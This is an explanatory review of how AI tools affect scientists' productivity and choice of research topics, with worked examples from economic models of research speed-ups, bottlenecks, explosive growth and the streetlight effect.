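# How AI tools affect scientists' output, specialisation and choice of topics

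## What is being measured

Scientists use artificial intelligence (AI) tools to search the literature, write code, predict the shapes of molecules and draft papers. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 600 scientists, nearly half of whom said they use some form of AI every day. Economists, sociologists and computer scientists have begun to study whether the tools make individual scientists more productive, whether they widen or narrow the range of questions scientists study, and how they shift work between people and machines and among specialists. The answers depend a good deal on what the researchers measure.

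Much of the economists' interest comes from concern about growth. In many economic models, long-run growth is the number of researchers multiplied by their research productivity. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that research effort has risen substantially while research productivity has fallen sharply. In its best-known example, the regular doubling of computer chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. One proposed cause is that newcomers must learn more before they can contribute, which Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*. If AI made researchers more productive, it could offset some of the decline.

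Not everyone accepts that research productivity is declining. An essay from the OECD uses American corn to illustrate the disagreement. Between 1980 and 2008, US agricultural research stayed at roughly the same level and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year, from around 100 bushels to around 150. That annual gain was 1.5% of the yield at the start of the period but only 1% at the end. Bloom and colleagues measure progress as a growth rate, so by their measure research became less productive, though its productivity was unchanged if progress is counted in bushels. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, call the growth-rate measure demanding and point out that each researcher can be producing more new ideas even while productivity measured this way falls.

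### Stages and tools

A research project usually involves choosing a question, reading what others have found, designing a study, collecting data, analysing them, writing up the results and getting through peer review. Agrawal and colleagues use the example of a team looking for a drug. The team's question is which small molecule will bind to a malfunctioning protein, when none is known to do so. By reading and thinking, the team narrows down the kind of molecule worth trying and decides what would count as success. In the design stage it picks particular candidates. It then tests in the laboratory whether they bind, analyses the results, writes a manuscript and has it judged by referees. Castellacci and colleagues add an earlier stage, winning funding, and a later one, other people's use of the results.

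The stages don't always happen in order. While designing candidates, a scientist may learn something that makes her go back and change the question. A stage that stays slow, called a bottleneck, limits the pace of the whole process. For example, a team that can design a thousand molecules a week but test only ten will get ten results a week.

Scientists use three forms of AI in this process. The first is the specialised model, which is built for one scientific task. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. The drug team can use the predicted shape to choose molecules that might fit, and may avoid the expense of working out the structure in the laboratory.

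A language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a general system that reads and writes text and code. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. All three researchers are affiliated with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. Scientists also asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate their own research questions.

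An AI agent is a language model that carries out many steps of a task by itself, using software tools. It relies on extra code around the model, which engineers call scaffolding. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, scaffolding gives the model a memory and access to literature search, scientific software and code execution, and lets it call on specialised models. Google's *Gemini for Science* describes a bundle for biologists that connects an agent to more than 30 databases and tools, including AlphaFold's database. Google says of its own product that analyses of protein structures and genomes now take minutes instead of hours. Other agents cover several stages of a project. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes Google's AI Co-scientist as covering everything from generating hypotheses to designing experiments.

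The three forms matter because studies often divide scientists into AI adopters and everyone else, and they draw the line in different places. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, count a natural scientist as an adopter if she has published a paper whose title and abstract indicate that AI was part of the research. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, count a scientist as an adopter from her first manuscript whose abstract shows statistical signs of language-model text onward. A biologist who has ChatGPT polish every draft but never uses AI in her experiments could therefore be an adopter in the second study but not the first, while a physicist who trains neural networks but writes without a language model would be an adopter only in the first.

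### Measures of productivity

The simplest measure is output, the number of papers or other products per scientist. Citations, the references later papers make to earlier ones, are a rough measure of influence. Researchers mostly measure hours saved by asking scientists, and those surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues reported saving nearly seven hours a week. Judged quality is someone else's assessment of the work, such as a referee's score or a journal's decision to publish.

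Hours saved is probably the weakest of these measures. In *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, the Chinese science reporter 许 (2026) quotes Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, who doubts the productivity gains reported by participants in the OpenAI study. Glynn says that people are poor judges of their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse. The time scientists spend checking the tool's output also has to be subtracted. A tool that cuts a coding job from four hours to one saves only one hour if the checking takes two. About 45% of the scientists OpenAI questioned said that checking and correcting answers limited the tool's value.

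The measures can easily move in opposite directions. A hypothetical chemist spends 1,800 hours a year on research. Without AI, she publishes four papers a year, each cited 10 times, and referees rate her work 7 out of 10 on average. With AI, she publishes six papers a year, each cited 6 times, and the average rating drops to 6. Her output rises by half and her time per paper falls from 450 hours to 300, but her total citations fall from 40 to 36, and the judged quality of her work falls too. One study could correctly report a 50% gain in productivity by counting papers, and another a 10% loss by counting citations.

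Castellacci and colleagues find at least five measures of research productivity in the literature and conclude that they "do not move together". Papers per researcher, the citation share of AI-assisted work, and performance in writing and coding experiments have all risen, but novelty and breakthroughs show no matching gain.

Quality may be getting harder to judge. Kusumegi and colleagues used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a stand-in for quality. More complex prose went with a better chance of publication among manuscripts without traces of a language model, but a worse chance among those with traces. Editors who used to take sophisticated writing as a hint of careful research can no longer rely on it, while the number of manuscripts is rising.

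### Individual and collective breadth

Individual breadth is the range of topics one scientist works on, and collective breadth is the range a whole field covers. Neither can be inferred from the other. Suppose four ecologists work in the same region, and an AI system then becomes available that identifies animals in photographs from automatic cameras.

| Ecologist | Studies before | Studies after |
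|---|---|---|
| First | foxes, mosses | foxes, owls, deer |
| Second | owls, snails | owls, deer, badgers |
| Third | deer, lichens | deer, badgers, foxes |
| Fourth | badgers, earthworms | badgers, foxes, owls |
| Topics per person | 2 | 3 |
| Topics in the field | 8 | 4 |

Each ecologist now studies a broader range of subjects and could truthfully say in a survey that AI had opened up new ones, but the field no longer studies mosses, snails, lichens or earthworms, which the cameras do not record. The reverse can also happen. If all four ecologists had studied the same three animals and each then settled on a different single species, individual breadth would fall from three to one while collective breadth rose from three to four.

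Counting topics by hand works for eight species, but Hao and colleagues examined 41 million papers, so they needed a computer to place each one as a point in a space where papers on related subjects lie close together. Each paper's position is a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. Distances between these points work the same way as distances between towns on a map, whose positions need only two numbers.

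The numbers come from a language model trained for the purpose. Cohan, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *SPECTER*, built the predecessor of the one that Hao and colleagues used. The model reads a paper's title and abstract and puts out its position. To teach it which papers belong together, Cohan and colleagues showed it about 684,000 sets of three: a paper, a second paper that the first one cites, and a third that it does not cite. For each set they computed a penalty:

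penalty = distance to the cited paper − distance to the uncited paper + 1, or zero if the result is negative.

The penalty is zero if the uncited paper is at least one unit farther from the first paper than the cited one is. If the cited paper is 4 units away and the uncited one 4.5, the penalty is 0.5, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. Some of the uncited papers were picked at random, which makes them easy to tell apart from the cited ones. Others were harder because the cited paper cites them but the first paper does not, so they are probably related to the first paper, but less closely. After training, the model doesn't need citations, so it can place a newly published paper.

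When papers are represented as points in a space, the breadth of a set of papers can be measured by how far they lie from their average position. In a simplified two-dimensional example, four papers at (1,1), (1,3), (3,1) and (3,3) have an average position of (2,2), and each lies about 1.4 units from it. Four papers at (0,0), (0,6), (8,0) and (8,6) have an average position of (4,3), and each lies 5 units from it. The second set is broader, although both contain four papers. Hao and colleagues base knowledge extent, their measure of collective breadth, on distances of this kind.

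Because the model learned from citations which papers are close, its distances probably reflect who cites whom as well as what papers are about. Two communities that study the same thing but don't cite each other may end up farther apart than their subjects warrant.

### Selection and difference-in-differences

When scientists who use AI publish more than those who don't, AI may be the reason, or they may already have been more productive. This is a selection problem, because people who adopt a tool can differ beforehand from those who don't. In early 2026, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists about agents that write code. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds men use AI coding agents*, researchers with typically male names use these agents more than twice as often as those with typically female names, even within the same discipline and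 career level. Economists have the highest adoption rate, at 39%, so comparing users with non-users partly compares economists with other social scientists. Anthropic is also running an experiment that assigns access to its coding agent at random, which removes the selection problem.

Where nobody has run an experiment, researchers often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. For example, half of a group of 200 biologists might start using a language model in 2023. The table gives the average number of papers per person.

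| | 2022 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 3 | 5 | +2 |
| Non-adopters | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Gap | 1 | 2 | +1 |

From 2022 to 2024, the adopters' annual output rose by two papers and the non-adopters' by one, perhaps because funding improved for everybody. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second change from the first and puts the effect of AI at one paper a year. Comparing the two groups only in 2024 gives two papers, but one of those is due to selection, because the adopters were already one paper ahead in 2022, before any of them had the tool. Comparing the adopters only with their own past also gives two, because it credits AI with a one-paper rise that the non-adopters had without it.

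The subtraction works only if the two groups would have gained equally without the tool. Earlier records provide a partial check. If the gap was already one paper in 2020, the two groups' output had been changing by the same amount, and the estimate looks reasonable. If both groups published two papers each in 2020, the adopters' lead was growing by one paper every two years before they used a language model. That trend alone would have given them a two-paper lead by 2024, so the true effect of AI could be zero.

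Kusumegi and colleagues compare adopters with similar non-adopters before and after adoption, and they say the result does not establish cause. One problem is that language model use can be detected only after a scientist posts a manuscript, so the recorded date of adoption tends to fall when the scientist is posting more papers than usual.

Their study of reading habits provides stronger evidence because a company set the date of the change. In February 2023 Microsoft added an AI chat tool to its search engine, Bing, and Google's users served as the unaffected group. Compared with readers who reached a large archive of preprints (papers posted before formal review) through Google, those who came through Bing opened books at a 26.3% higher rate after the launch. But people choose their search engine, so if enthusiasts moved from Google to Bing to try the new tool, some of the change came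 from a shift in who used Bing.

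## Economic models of how far AI can speed up research

Economists were modelling AI's effect on research before chatbots came into common use. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, suggested that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve". For example, a drug team that designs molecules faster than it can test them is limited by testing. The two Joneses have since developed the idea separately. Benjamin Jones, of Northwestern University, studies how much faster a particular field of research could go, while Charles Jones, of Stanford University, studies growth in the whole economy.

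### Research as a set of tasks

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a collection of tasks, some of which machines can do as well as people. A laboratory has a fixed budget and spreads it over the tasks to get as much progress as possible. It gives a task to a machine only if the machine gets more done per dollar than a person would. When the machines improve, research speeds up by a factor η:

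η = [1 − s(1 − λ^(−b))]^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

- η is the new rate of progress divided by the old one.
- s is the share of the research budget that goes on tasks machines do.
- λ is the number of times more productive the machines become at those tasks.
- θ describes how well extra work on one task makes up for a shortage of another. Jones assumes it is below zero, and the further below zero it is, the tighter the bottlenecks.
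- b is shorthand for the fraction containing θ.

The arithmetic is simplest when tasks can't replace one another at all. In that case b equals 1 and the formula becomes η = 1/(1 − s + s/λ), which computer scientists know as Amdahl's Law. Suppose a project takes 100 days, each costing the same, and AI can do the work of 60 of them. If AI does that work ten times faster, it takes 6 days. With the other 40 days unchanged, the project takes 46 days, which is about 2.2 times faster. Even if AI finished its part instantly, 40 days of work would remain, so the project can never go more than 2.5 times faster. If AI can do 90 of the 100 days' work, again ten times faster, the project takes 19 days, which is about 5.3 times faster, and the limit is 10 times.

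Widening the range of tasks the machine can do therefore matters more here than making it faster. Making it infinitely fast instead of ten times faster adds only about 0.3 to the first speed-up, while raising its share of the work from 60% to 90% more than doubles that speed-up.

### When one task can replace another

The assumption that tasks can't replace one another is strict. A drug team with very good computer predictions may need fewer laboratory tests, and a team with plenty of data may be able to use a cruder analysis. The table shows the speed-up from Jones's formula for different values of θ, assuming the laboratory can reallocate its budget.

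| How well tasks replace one another | 60% of the work, ten times faster | 60%, infinitely fast | 90% of the work, ten times faster | 90%, infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (θ → −∞) | 2.2 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |
| Partly (θ = −1) | 2.9 | 6.3 | 6.8 | 100 |
| More easily (θ = 0) | 4.0 | no ceiling | 7.9 | no ceiling |

Moderate improvements in AI give fairly similar results in all three rows, but the ceilings are very different. The last row lies just outside the range Jones allows. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) uses it in a model of which ideas firms choose to combine. In that case, research still stops if any task is left out, but enough progress on the other tasks can make up for a slow one.

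Jones's evidence on θ comes from his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor on hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found values below zero in every field, with a median of about −1. But they estimated θ from differences in the people on each project, and machines may not combine with people in the same way.

Jones also points to the history of computing. He would need a lifetime to invert by hand the matrix for one regression on a large dataset. His computer does it in a minute, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses the same example and observes that people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. This is good evidence about tools that do one job, but weaker evidence about an AI agent that could also pick the hypothesis, because such an agent would take over one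 of the slow tasks.

With θ at −1, the formula gives modest gains from improving only what machines already do. Labour accounts for about two thirds of research spending in American and OECD figures. If machines became infinitely productive at the tasks covered by the remaining third, research would go 2.25 times faster. But much of that third goes on buildings, materials and instruments such as telescopes. If AI can do only half of the non-labour tasks, the maximum speed-up falls to 1.44 times.

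Larger gains require AI to take over work that people do now. With infinitely productive machines and θ still at −1, the ceiling is 1/[ρ(1 − s)]², where ρ is the fraction of today's human tasks that people still do. This ceiling is 4 if machines take over a quarter of those tasks and 225 if they take over nine tenths. The second figure is far-fetched, since it also requires microscopes and particle accelerators to become infinitely productive.

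Agrawal and colleagues quote a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, roughly a tenfold speed-up. In Jones's model, with θ at −1, AI, however intelligent, cannot produce that speed-up without taking over about half of what human researchers do. Once AI has taken over 80%, machines about ten times as productive as today's would be enough.

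Jones proposes measuring the quantities in his formula with benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare AI systems. His example is PaperBench, in which AI systems try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, with the work divided into 8,316 individually graded tasks. The best system in 2025 managed 21% of the tasks. Such scores go out of date quickly, but together with the cost of each task they show where AI has an advantage over people. To estimate θ, experimenters could vary the effort put into particular tasks and measure how much the final result changes.

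The model also predicts that AI will speed up pure mathematics and software design far more than drug development or particle physics, where experiments make up much of the work. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, explains that in software, even testing happens on a computer, so AI can go from question to test thousands of times without waiting for a laboratory.

### Choosing what to test

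When tests are slow and expensive, a team can save time by running fewer of them. In a model Agrawal, McHale and Oettl presented in 2023 and 2024, AI estimates each candidate's chance of success, and the team tests the candidates in order, starting with the most promising. It stops when it finds one that works or when further testing is no longer worth the cost.

For example, suppose exactly one of 1,000 molecules binds to a protein. Finding it is worth $2 million, and each test costs $10,000. Without any prediction, each molecule has a 0.1% chance of binding, so testing it brings in $2,000 on average. Testing molecules at random until one binds would take about 500 tests on average and cost about $5 million, so a research team would do better not to start.

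Now suppose AI picks out 50 molecules that together have a 60% chance of including the right one. Each has a 1.2% chance, so the first test is worth $24,000. Because the team stops once it succeeds, it will run about 35 tests on average and spend about $350,000 for an expected return of $1.2 million. If all 50 fail, it gives up, because the remaining 950 are hardly more promising than at the start.

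AI has reduced the number of tests a team needs for each success, but the team now runs tests it wouldn't have run before, so total testing could rise. Companies' records could show whether teams that use AI need fewer tests per success, start more searches and abandon failing ones sooner. If AI suggests candidates faster than laboratories can handle them, a queue should also build up, and some scientists already report backlogs of untested hypotheses.

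Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, model an AI that condenses existing knowledge for people to recombine. This saves people effort but may filter out information that later turns out to be valuable. In their model, AI speeds up innovation when knowledge is very scarce or very abundant, but at levels in between, faster progress in AI can slow innovation. One could look for this pattern by comparing fields with different amounts of accumulated knowledge.

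In their 2026 model, Agrawal and colleagues make the choice of tests one of four stages:

productivity of science = α × β × γ × δ

Here α is the chance that a team comes up with a question in a given period, β is its productivity in finding ideas, γ is the chance that a test proposed by AI succeeds, and δ is the number of tests a scientist can run in that period. A search takes 1/γ tests on average, so if AI raises γ from one in 1,000 to one in 50, the expected number of tests falls from 1,000 to 50.

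Because the stages multiply, a tenfold rise in γ makes science ten times as productive per scientist even if nothing else improves. Benjamin Jones's formula gives a smaller gain as long as people do some of the work. In Agrawal and colleagues' model, better predictions don't give a team more questions or ideas, so the gain comes from making the same number of discoveries with fewer people. Science as a whole makes more discoveries only if the scientists who are no longer needed pursue questions of their own.

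### Who can use the tools

A tool also has little effect if few scientists know how to use it. Agrawal and colleagues therefore divide scientists into ordinary scientists and AI experts, who know their field and can also use AI in it. As AI improves, it can be used for more research tasks, and the AI experts take over those tasks from ordinary scientists. The benefit of each improvement depends on how many AI experts there are.

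A simplified calculation shows why the gains can grow more than proportionally. Suppose AI is usable for 20% of tasks, 10% of scientists are experts, and the work is spread evenly. Experts can then use AI in 2% of all the work. Doubling either the range of tasks or the number of experts raises this to 4%, while doubling both raises it to 8%, four times the original figure.

Scarce experts command high wages, so employers can't afford to use them everywhere AI would help. Training more experts also lowers this pay premium, which makes it economical to use AI for more tasks. Two testable predictions follow. The same improvement in AI should raise output more in fields with a larger share of trained scientists, and the experts' pay premium should grow as the tools improve but shrink as training spreads. A comparison between fields would have to account for selection, since scientists are more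 likely to get training where AI already works well.

In another version of the model, everyone has AI and scientists differ in their other skills. AI changes which tasks they can do, so they move between tasks, which can create new bottlenecks. Agrawal and colleagues measure how evenly people are spread using the geometric mean, which drops sharply when any task is short of staff. For twelve people working on three tasks, the geometric mean is 4 if they are divided equally, but about 2.2 if ten work on one task and one on each of the others. In materials science, Agrawal and colleagues expect AI to draw people into designing new compounds, while few work on making them in the laboratory.

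Agrawal and colleagues assume that human judgement will stay hard for AI to match for about ten years, and their conclusion that AI will mainly assist scientists depends on this.

### How tightly bottlenecks bind

Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply the task-based account to the whole economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They call the tasks that hold everything else back "weak links". In their model, research produces ideas that improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. This loop speeds up growth, but the tasks still done by people slow it down.

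Jones and Tonetti measure how well tasks replace one another using the elasticity of substitution instead of θ. They set it at 0.3, which corresponds to a θ of about −2.3. They therefore assume tighter bottlenecks than Benjamin Jones found in the typical research field, where his median θ of −1 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5.

Even with the same elasticity, the two approaches can give different answers. Suppose tasks that account for a third of spending become infinitely productive and the elasticity is 0.5. Benjamin Jones's formula gives a speed-up of 2.25 times, because the laboratory moves the money it saves to the remaining tasks. The formula Charles Jones and Tonetti use for a sudden change of this kind gives 1.5 times, because output from the remaining tasks stays the same. With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, Charles Jones and Tonetti put the gain at only 18%.

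A March 2026 draft, labelled preliminary, simulates two paths for future economic growth. The first continues the pattern of American business since 1950, in which machines' productivity at their tasks grew about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. By 2060, incomes are only 13% higher than they would be if growth had stayed constant. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points. Growth then approaches 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. Infinite income is impossible in reality, but in the model it means that growth keeps accelerating without settling at any rate.

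Whether growth settles depends on a number they call Φ, which measures how strongly each gain feeds into further gains. When none of the tasks is permanently closed to machines but a few always remain for people, growth eventually settles if Φ is below 1 and explodes if it is above 1. Jones and Tonetti give an approximation:

Φ ≈ [growth of people's productivity at their tasks + automation rate/(1 − σ)] / growth of total output

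Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, and the automation rate is how fast the share of tasks left to people shrinks. For American business, the calculation is (0.5% + 1.7%/0.7)/3%, or about 1. With the computer industry's automation rate of 4%, Φ is about 2.

The historical case is therefore very close to the dividing line. If σ were 0.5, as in the median research field, and nothing else changed, Φ would be 1.3 and growth would eventually explode. The automation rate is uncertain too. Jones and Tonetti obtained it by asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over at different dates, and they call this measurement "heroic". When they halve the rate, their estimate of how much faster machines than people have improved in American business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

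Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that growth could accelerate much sooner. They model several research sectors in which discoveries in one help research in the others. Better software, for example, helps engineers design chips that can run still better software. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and only 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity, the point at which growth becomes infinite, within six years. The result holds with bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

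The two groups differ more in their forecasts than in their views of the mechanism. In Jones and Tonetti's model, too, growth can explode once machines have taken over the weak links. Much of the difference comes from how quickly each group expects that to happen. Jones and Tonetti estimate the speed from the history of automation, while Davidson and colleagues estimate it from recent progress in AI. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Charles Jones readily accepts that AI capabilities will keep growing very rapidly.

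Growth forecasts depend heavily on how soon automation is expected to arrive. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) discusses a version of Jones and Tonetti's paper in which growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the fastest scenario. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, predicting that automation will come earlier than Charles Jones allows for.

National growth figures may take a long time to show how far AI can speed up research. In Jones and Tonetti's historical scenario, an economy that eventually automates everything looks the same for the next 75 years as one that never does. The automation rate would be more informative, since a lasting rise from 1.7% towards 4% would mean the economy was leaving its historical path. The results of Davidson and colleagues' simulation depend on the share of non-software research that AI takes over, so one could check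 whether that share reaches 5% and whether progress then speeds up across sectors.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization Constraints Could Delay a Technological Singularity* describes the usual test for AI research alone, which compares how fast algorithms have improved with how fast the research effort behind them has grown. If algorithms improved by 15% a year while effort grew by 10%, AI that did the research itself would bring faster and faster progress. If they improved by only 8%, progress would slow down as ideas became harder to find. Epoch AI adds that limits on working in parallel could delay the acceleration. When each experiment depends on the result of the last, a million AI researchers may not finish much sooner than a thousand.

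## Economic models of which questions scientists choose

AI could speed up research while narrowing the range of questions scientists study. In most economic models of how scientists choose projects, a scientist weighs a project's chance of success against the value of success. AI changes the choice when it improves the chances of some projects more than others.

Suppose a scientist can take on one of two projects. The first has plenty of existing data, a 0.5 chance of success and a value of 2 if it succeeds. The second has little existing data and a 0.2 chance of success, but a value of 6 if it succeeds.

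| | Data-rich project | Data-poor project | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 | 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 | data-poor |
| AI helps only the data-rich project | 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 | 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 | data-rich |
| AI helps both | 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 | 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 | data-poor |

In the last row, AI multiplies both chances by 1.5, so the ranking doesn't change. The data-poor project can still rank first even if AI helps it less. When the data-rich project has a 0.75 chance, the data-poor one needs only a chance above 0.25. Agrawal and colleagues expect the returns to AI to differ between fields with plenty of data, such as biology, and fields where informative anomalies are scarce, such as physics. That would make the middle row more likely.

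### Filling gaps between known answers

*A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) places all questions along a line, like doses of a drug. Neighbouring questions have similar answers, and uncertainty grows with distance from the nearest known answer. In this model, AI can only fill gaps between known answers. If doctors know a drug's effects at 10 mg and 50 mg, AI can predict the effect of 30 mg but not of 100 mg. It also can't fill the gap if the known doses are too far apart.

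A scientist extending the known range has to decide how far beyond the highest tested dose to go. Her reward depends on how much her result improves other people's decisions, such as what doctors prescribe. Without AI, a result at distance d is worth

value = d − d²/(6q)

where q is the most uncertainty decision-makers will accept before they refuse to act. The part subtracted reflects their uncertainty about the doses in between. If AI can bridge the gap, that uncertainty disappears and the value is simply d.

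For example, if q is 10 and research costs almost nothing, the best step without AI is 30 units long and worth 15.

| Widest gap AI can bridge | Value of a step that long | What the scientist does |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | ignores AI and takes a step of 30, worth 15 |
| 20 | 20 | shortens her step to 20 |
| 40 | 40 | lengthens her step to 40 |

AI that can bridge less than 15 units makes no difference. If it can bridge between 15 and 30, the scientist does less novel research than she would without AI, which Gans calls working "to the AI". AI makes her more ambitious only if it can bridge more than 30. The middle range disappears if research is expensive enough.

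Gans regards the shorter steps as a gain in efficiency, because reliable answers across a short gap can be worth more than uncertain ones across a long gap. This is true of the immediate benefit, but a distant discovery also gives later researchers more to build on, which scientists in the model ignore. A planner who counted those later benefits would keep taking long steps for some time after scientists had switched to short ones. Even without AI, scientists in the model are less adventurous than the planner would like, and moderately capable AI can make this worse.

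These results concern AI used by people who apply research, such as doctors. Gans also considers AI that scientists use themselves, which encourages them to consolidate existing knowledge because it makes work in established areas easier. Most of the AI tools scientists have are of this second kind. The more hopeful result, that strong AI leads to bolder research, therefore depends on scientists considering what other people's AI can do with the answers when they choose questions.

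Gans (2025), in *Growth in AI Knowledge*, extends the idea to the whole economy. AI that can span wide gaps in knowledge encourages exploration and speeds up long-run growth. AI with a narrow range encourages incremental work, which may raise efficiency for a while but slows the arrival of new ideas. Bazzichi and colleagues point out that exploration in this model also leaves known answers more thinly spread, which can itself slow growth.

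Both of Gans's results assume that AI is good at filling gaps, and in *A Quest for AI Knowledge* it fills them perfectly. Nobody in that model has a reason to experiment in a gap that AI covers, so if AI were wrong there, the mistake could last. In *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery*, Cang (2026) gave two AI agents, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, data from which a narrow peak was missing and let them choose further measurements. A common strategy is to measure where competing explanations disagree most, but the simple curves that fitted the starting data all agreed across the gap. Both agents sampled the peak's region less often than a random search did, and the one that followed disagreement more closely missed the peak in all 32 trials. Experiments found the peak when they sampled the gap early and followed up on the results.

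AI may also become able to answer questions well beyond existing knowledge. *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models AI "geniuses" working alongside human ones. In the short run, the human geniuses move away from the questions that suit AI and specialise in those furthest from what is known, where their advantage over AI is greatest.

### Competition for distant ideas

Bazzichi and colleagues model firms that create new products by combining existing ideas. Combinations of distant ideas fail more often but pay more when they succeed. A successful firm has a monopoly until a rival replaces its product. AI makes every combination easier, especially distant ones. But it helps rivals too, and lower research costs bring more of them into the market. A distant discovery also creates more opportunities for others, so the firm that makes it can expect to lose its monopoly sooner.

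A monopoly's value is its annual profit divided by the sum of the discount rate and the annual rate at which rivals replace it. The next table uses the 5% discount rate from Bazzichi and colleagues' simulations. Its other numbers are invented.

| | Nearby idea, little AI | Distant idea, little AI | Nearby idea, much AI | Distant idea, much AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 50% | 20% | 60% | 25% |
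| Annual profit (millions) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Yearly replacement rate | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Value if it succeeds (millions) | 10 | 26.7 | 4 | 8.9 |
| Expected value (millions) | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

AI raises the distant idea's chance of success by a quarter and the nearby idea's by a fifth, yet the firm switches to the nearby idea. Rivals replace the distant product twice as fast in both cases. This matters a great deal when replacement is fast, but less when it is slow, because the firm already discounts profits far in the future.

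In the main simulation, firms pursue more distant discoveries as AI takes on more research tasks, until it does about 80% of them, and then pursue less distant ones. With other assumptions, the turning point comes at about 25%. Knowledge growth keeps rising after that, because discoveries are smaller but more frequent, and peaks when AI does about 70% of the tasks. The simulations show that a reversal is possible, but their turning points differ too much to be a good guide to when it would happen. If distant discoveries created no extra opportunities for rivals, more AI would never lead firms to pursue less distant ones.

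As AI improves, scientists in Gans's model become less ambitious and then more ambitious, whereas firms in Bazzichi and colleagues' model become more ambitious and then less. The two results are compatible because Gans varies the width of the gaps AI can bridge, while Bazzichi and colleagues vary the share of research tasks it performs. A study that only divides scientists into adopters and non-adopters cannot separate these two changes.

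It is also doubtful how far a model of firms applies to academics, and this one probably fits a drug company better than a university ecology department. A firm in the model earns nothing once a rival replaces its product, even if the rival built on its discovery, whereas an academic in the same position gets cited. Academics also lose less by coming second. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate by the economists Hill and Stein that follow-on projects receive about 79% as many citations as similar projects that got there first. The prospect of others building on a discovery could therefore attract an academic, although it deters a firm.

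Academic rewards can also distort the choice of questions. Gans (2025), in *A Simplified Quest for Knowledge*, finds that rewarding people for shared rather than unique contributions leads to too much work on filling gaps. If followers receive almost as much credit as pioneers, academics have less reason to take the risk of going first.

### The streetlight effect

Researchers tend to study what is easy to study. The New Republic's *Big Data's Streetlight Effect* compares this tendency to an old joke in which a drunk looks for his lost wallet under a streetlight because the light is better there than where he dropped it. AI could strengthen the tendency by making data-rich subjects even easier to study.

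Hoelzemann and colleagues show that the effect can arise even when the data are accurate and everyone behaves rationally. In their model, researchers choose among projects over two periods. After the first period, everyone sees the results and can switch to the best project anyone has found. In one example, five researchers choose among five projects. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth nothing, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15.

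If nobody knows anything about the projects, each researcher tries a different one. There is a 67% chance that at least one of them finds a project worth 15. On average, each researcher earns 3.6 in the first period and 11.0 in the second, or about 14.6 altogether.

Now suppose the researchers learn from a database that one of the projects is worth 6. A researcher who chooses it in both periods earns 12. One who explores alone can expect 3.6 in the first period and 7.8 in the second, a total of 11.4. So everyone chooses the known project, and nobody finds one worth 15. If four of them had explored the other four projects, those four would have averaged 14.9, and the fifth would have averaged 17.3 by taking the known project first and then using the others' discoveries. Everyone would therefore do better if some of them explored, but each would prefer to leave the exploring to others.

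Information does harm mainly when it is about a project good enough to keep working on. Information about a worthless project does much less harm, because researchers avoid the project.

Hoelzemann and colleagues also ran a version of the game online with 180 participants, who looked for gems hidden in five mountains. Groups that started with no information found a diamond in every round that contained one, but groups that knew from the start where a medium-value ruby was found a diamond in 46% of those rounds. Knowing the ruby's location also reduced group earnings by about 5%.

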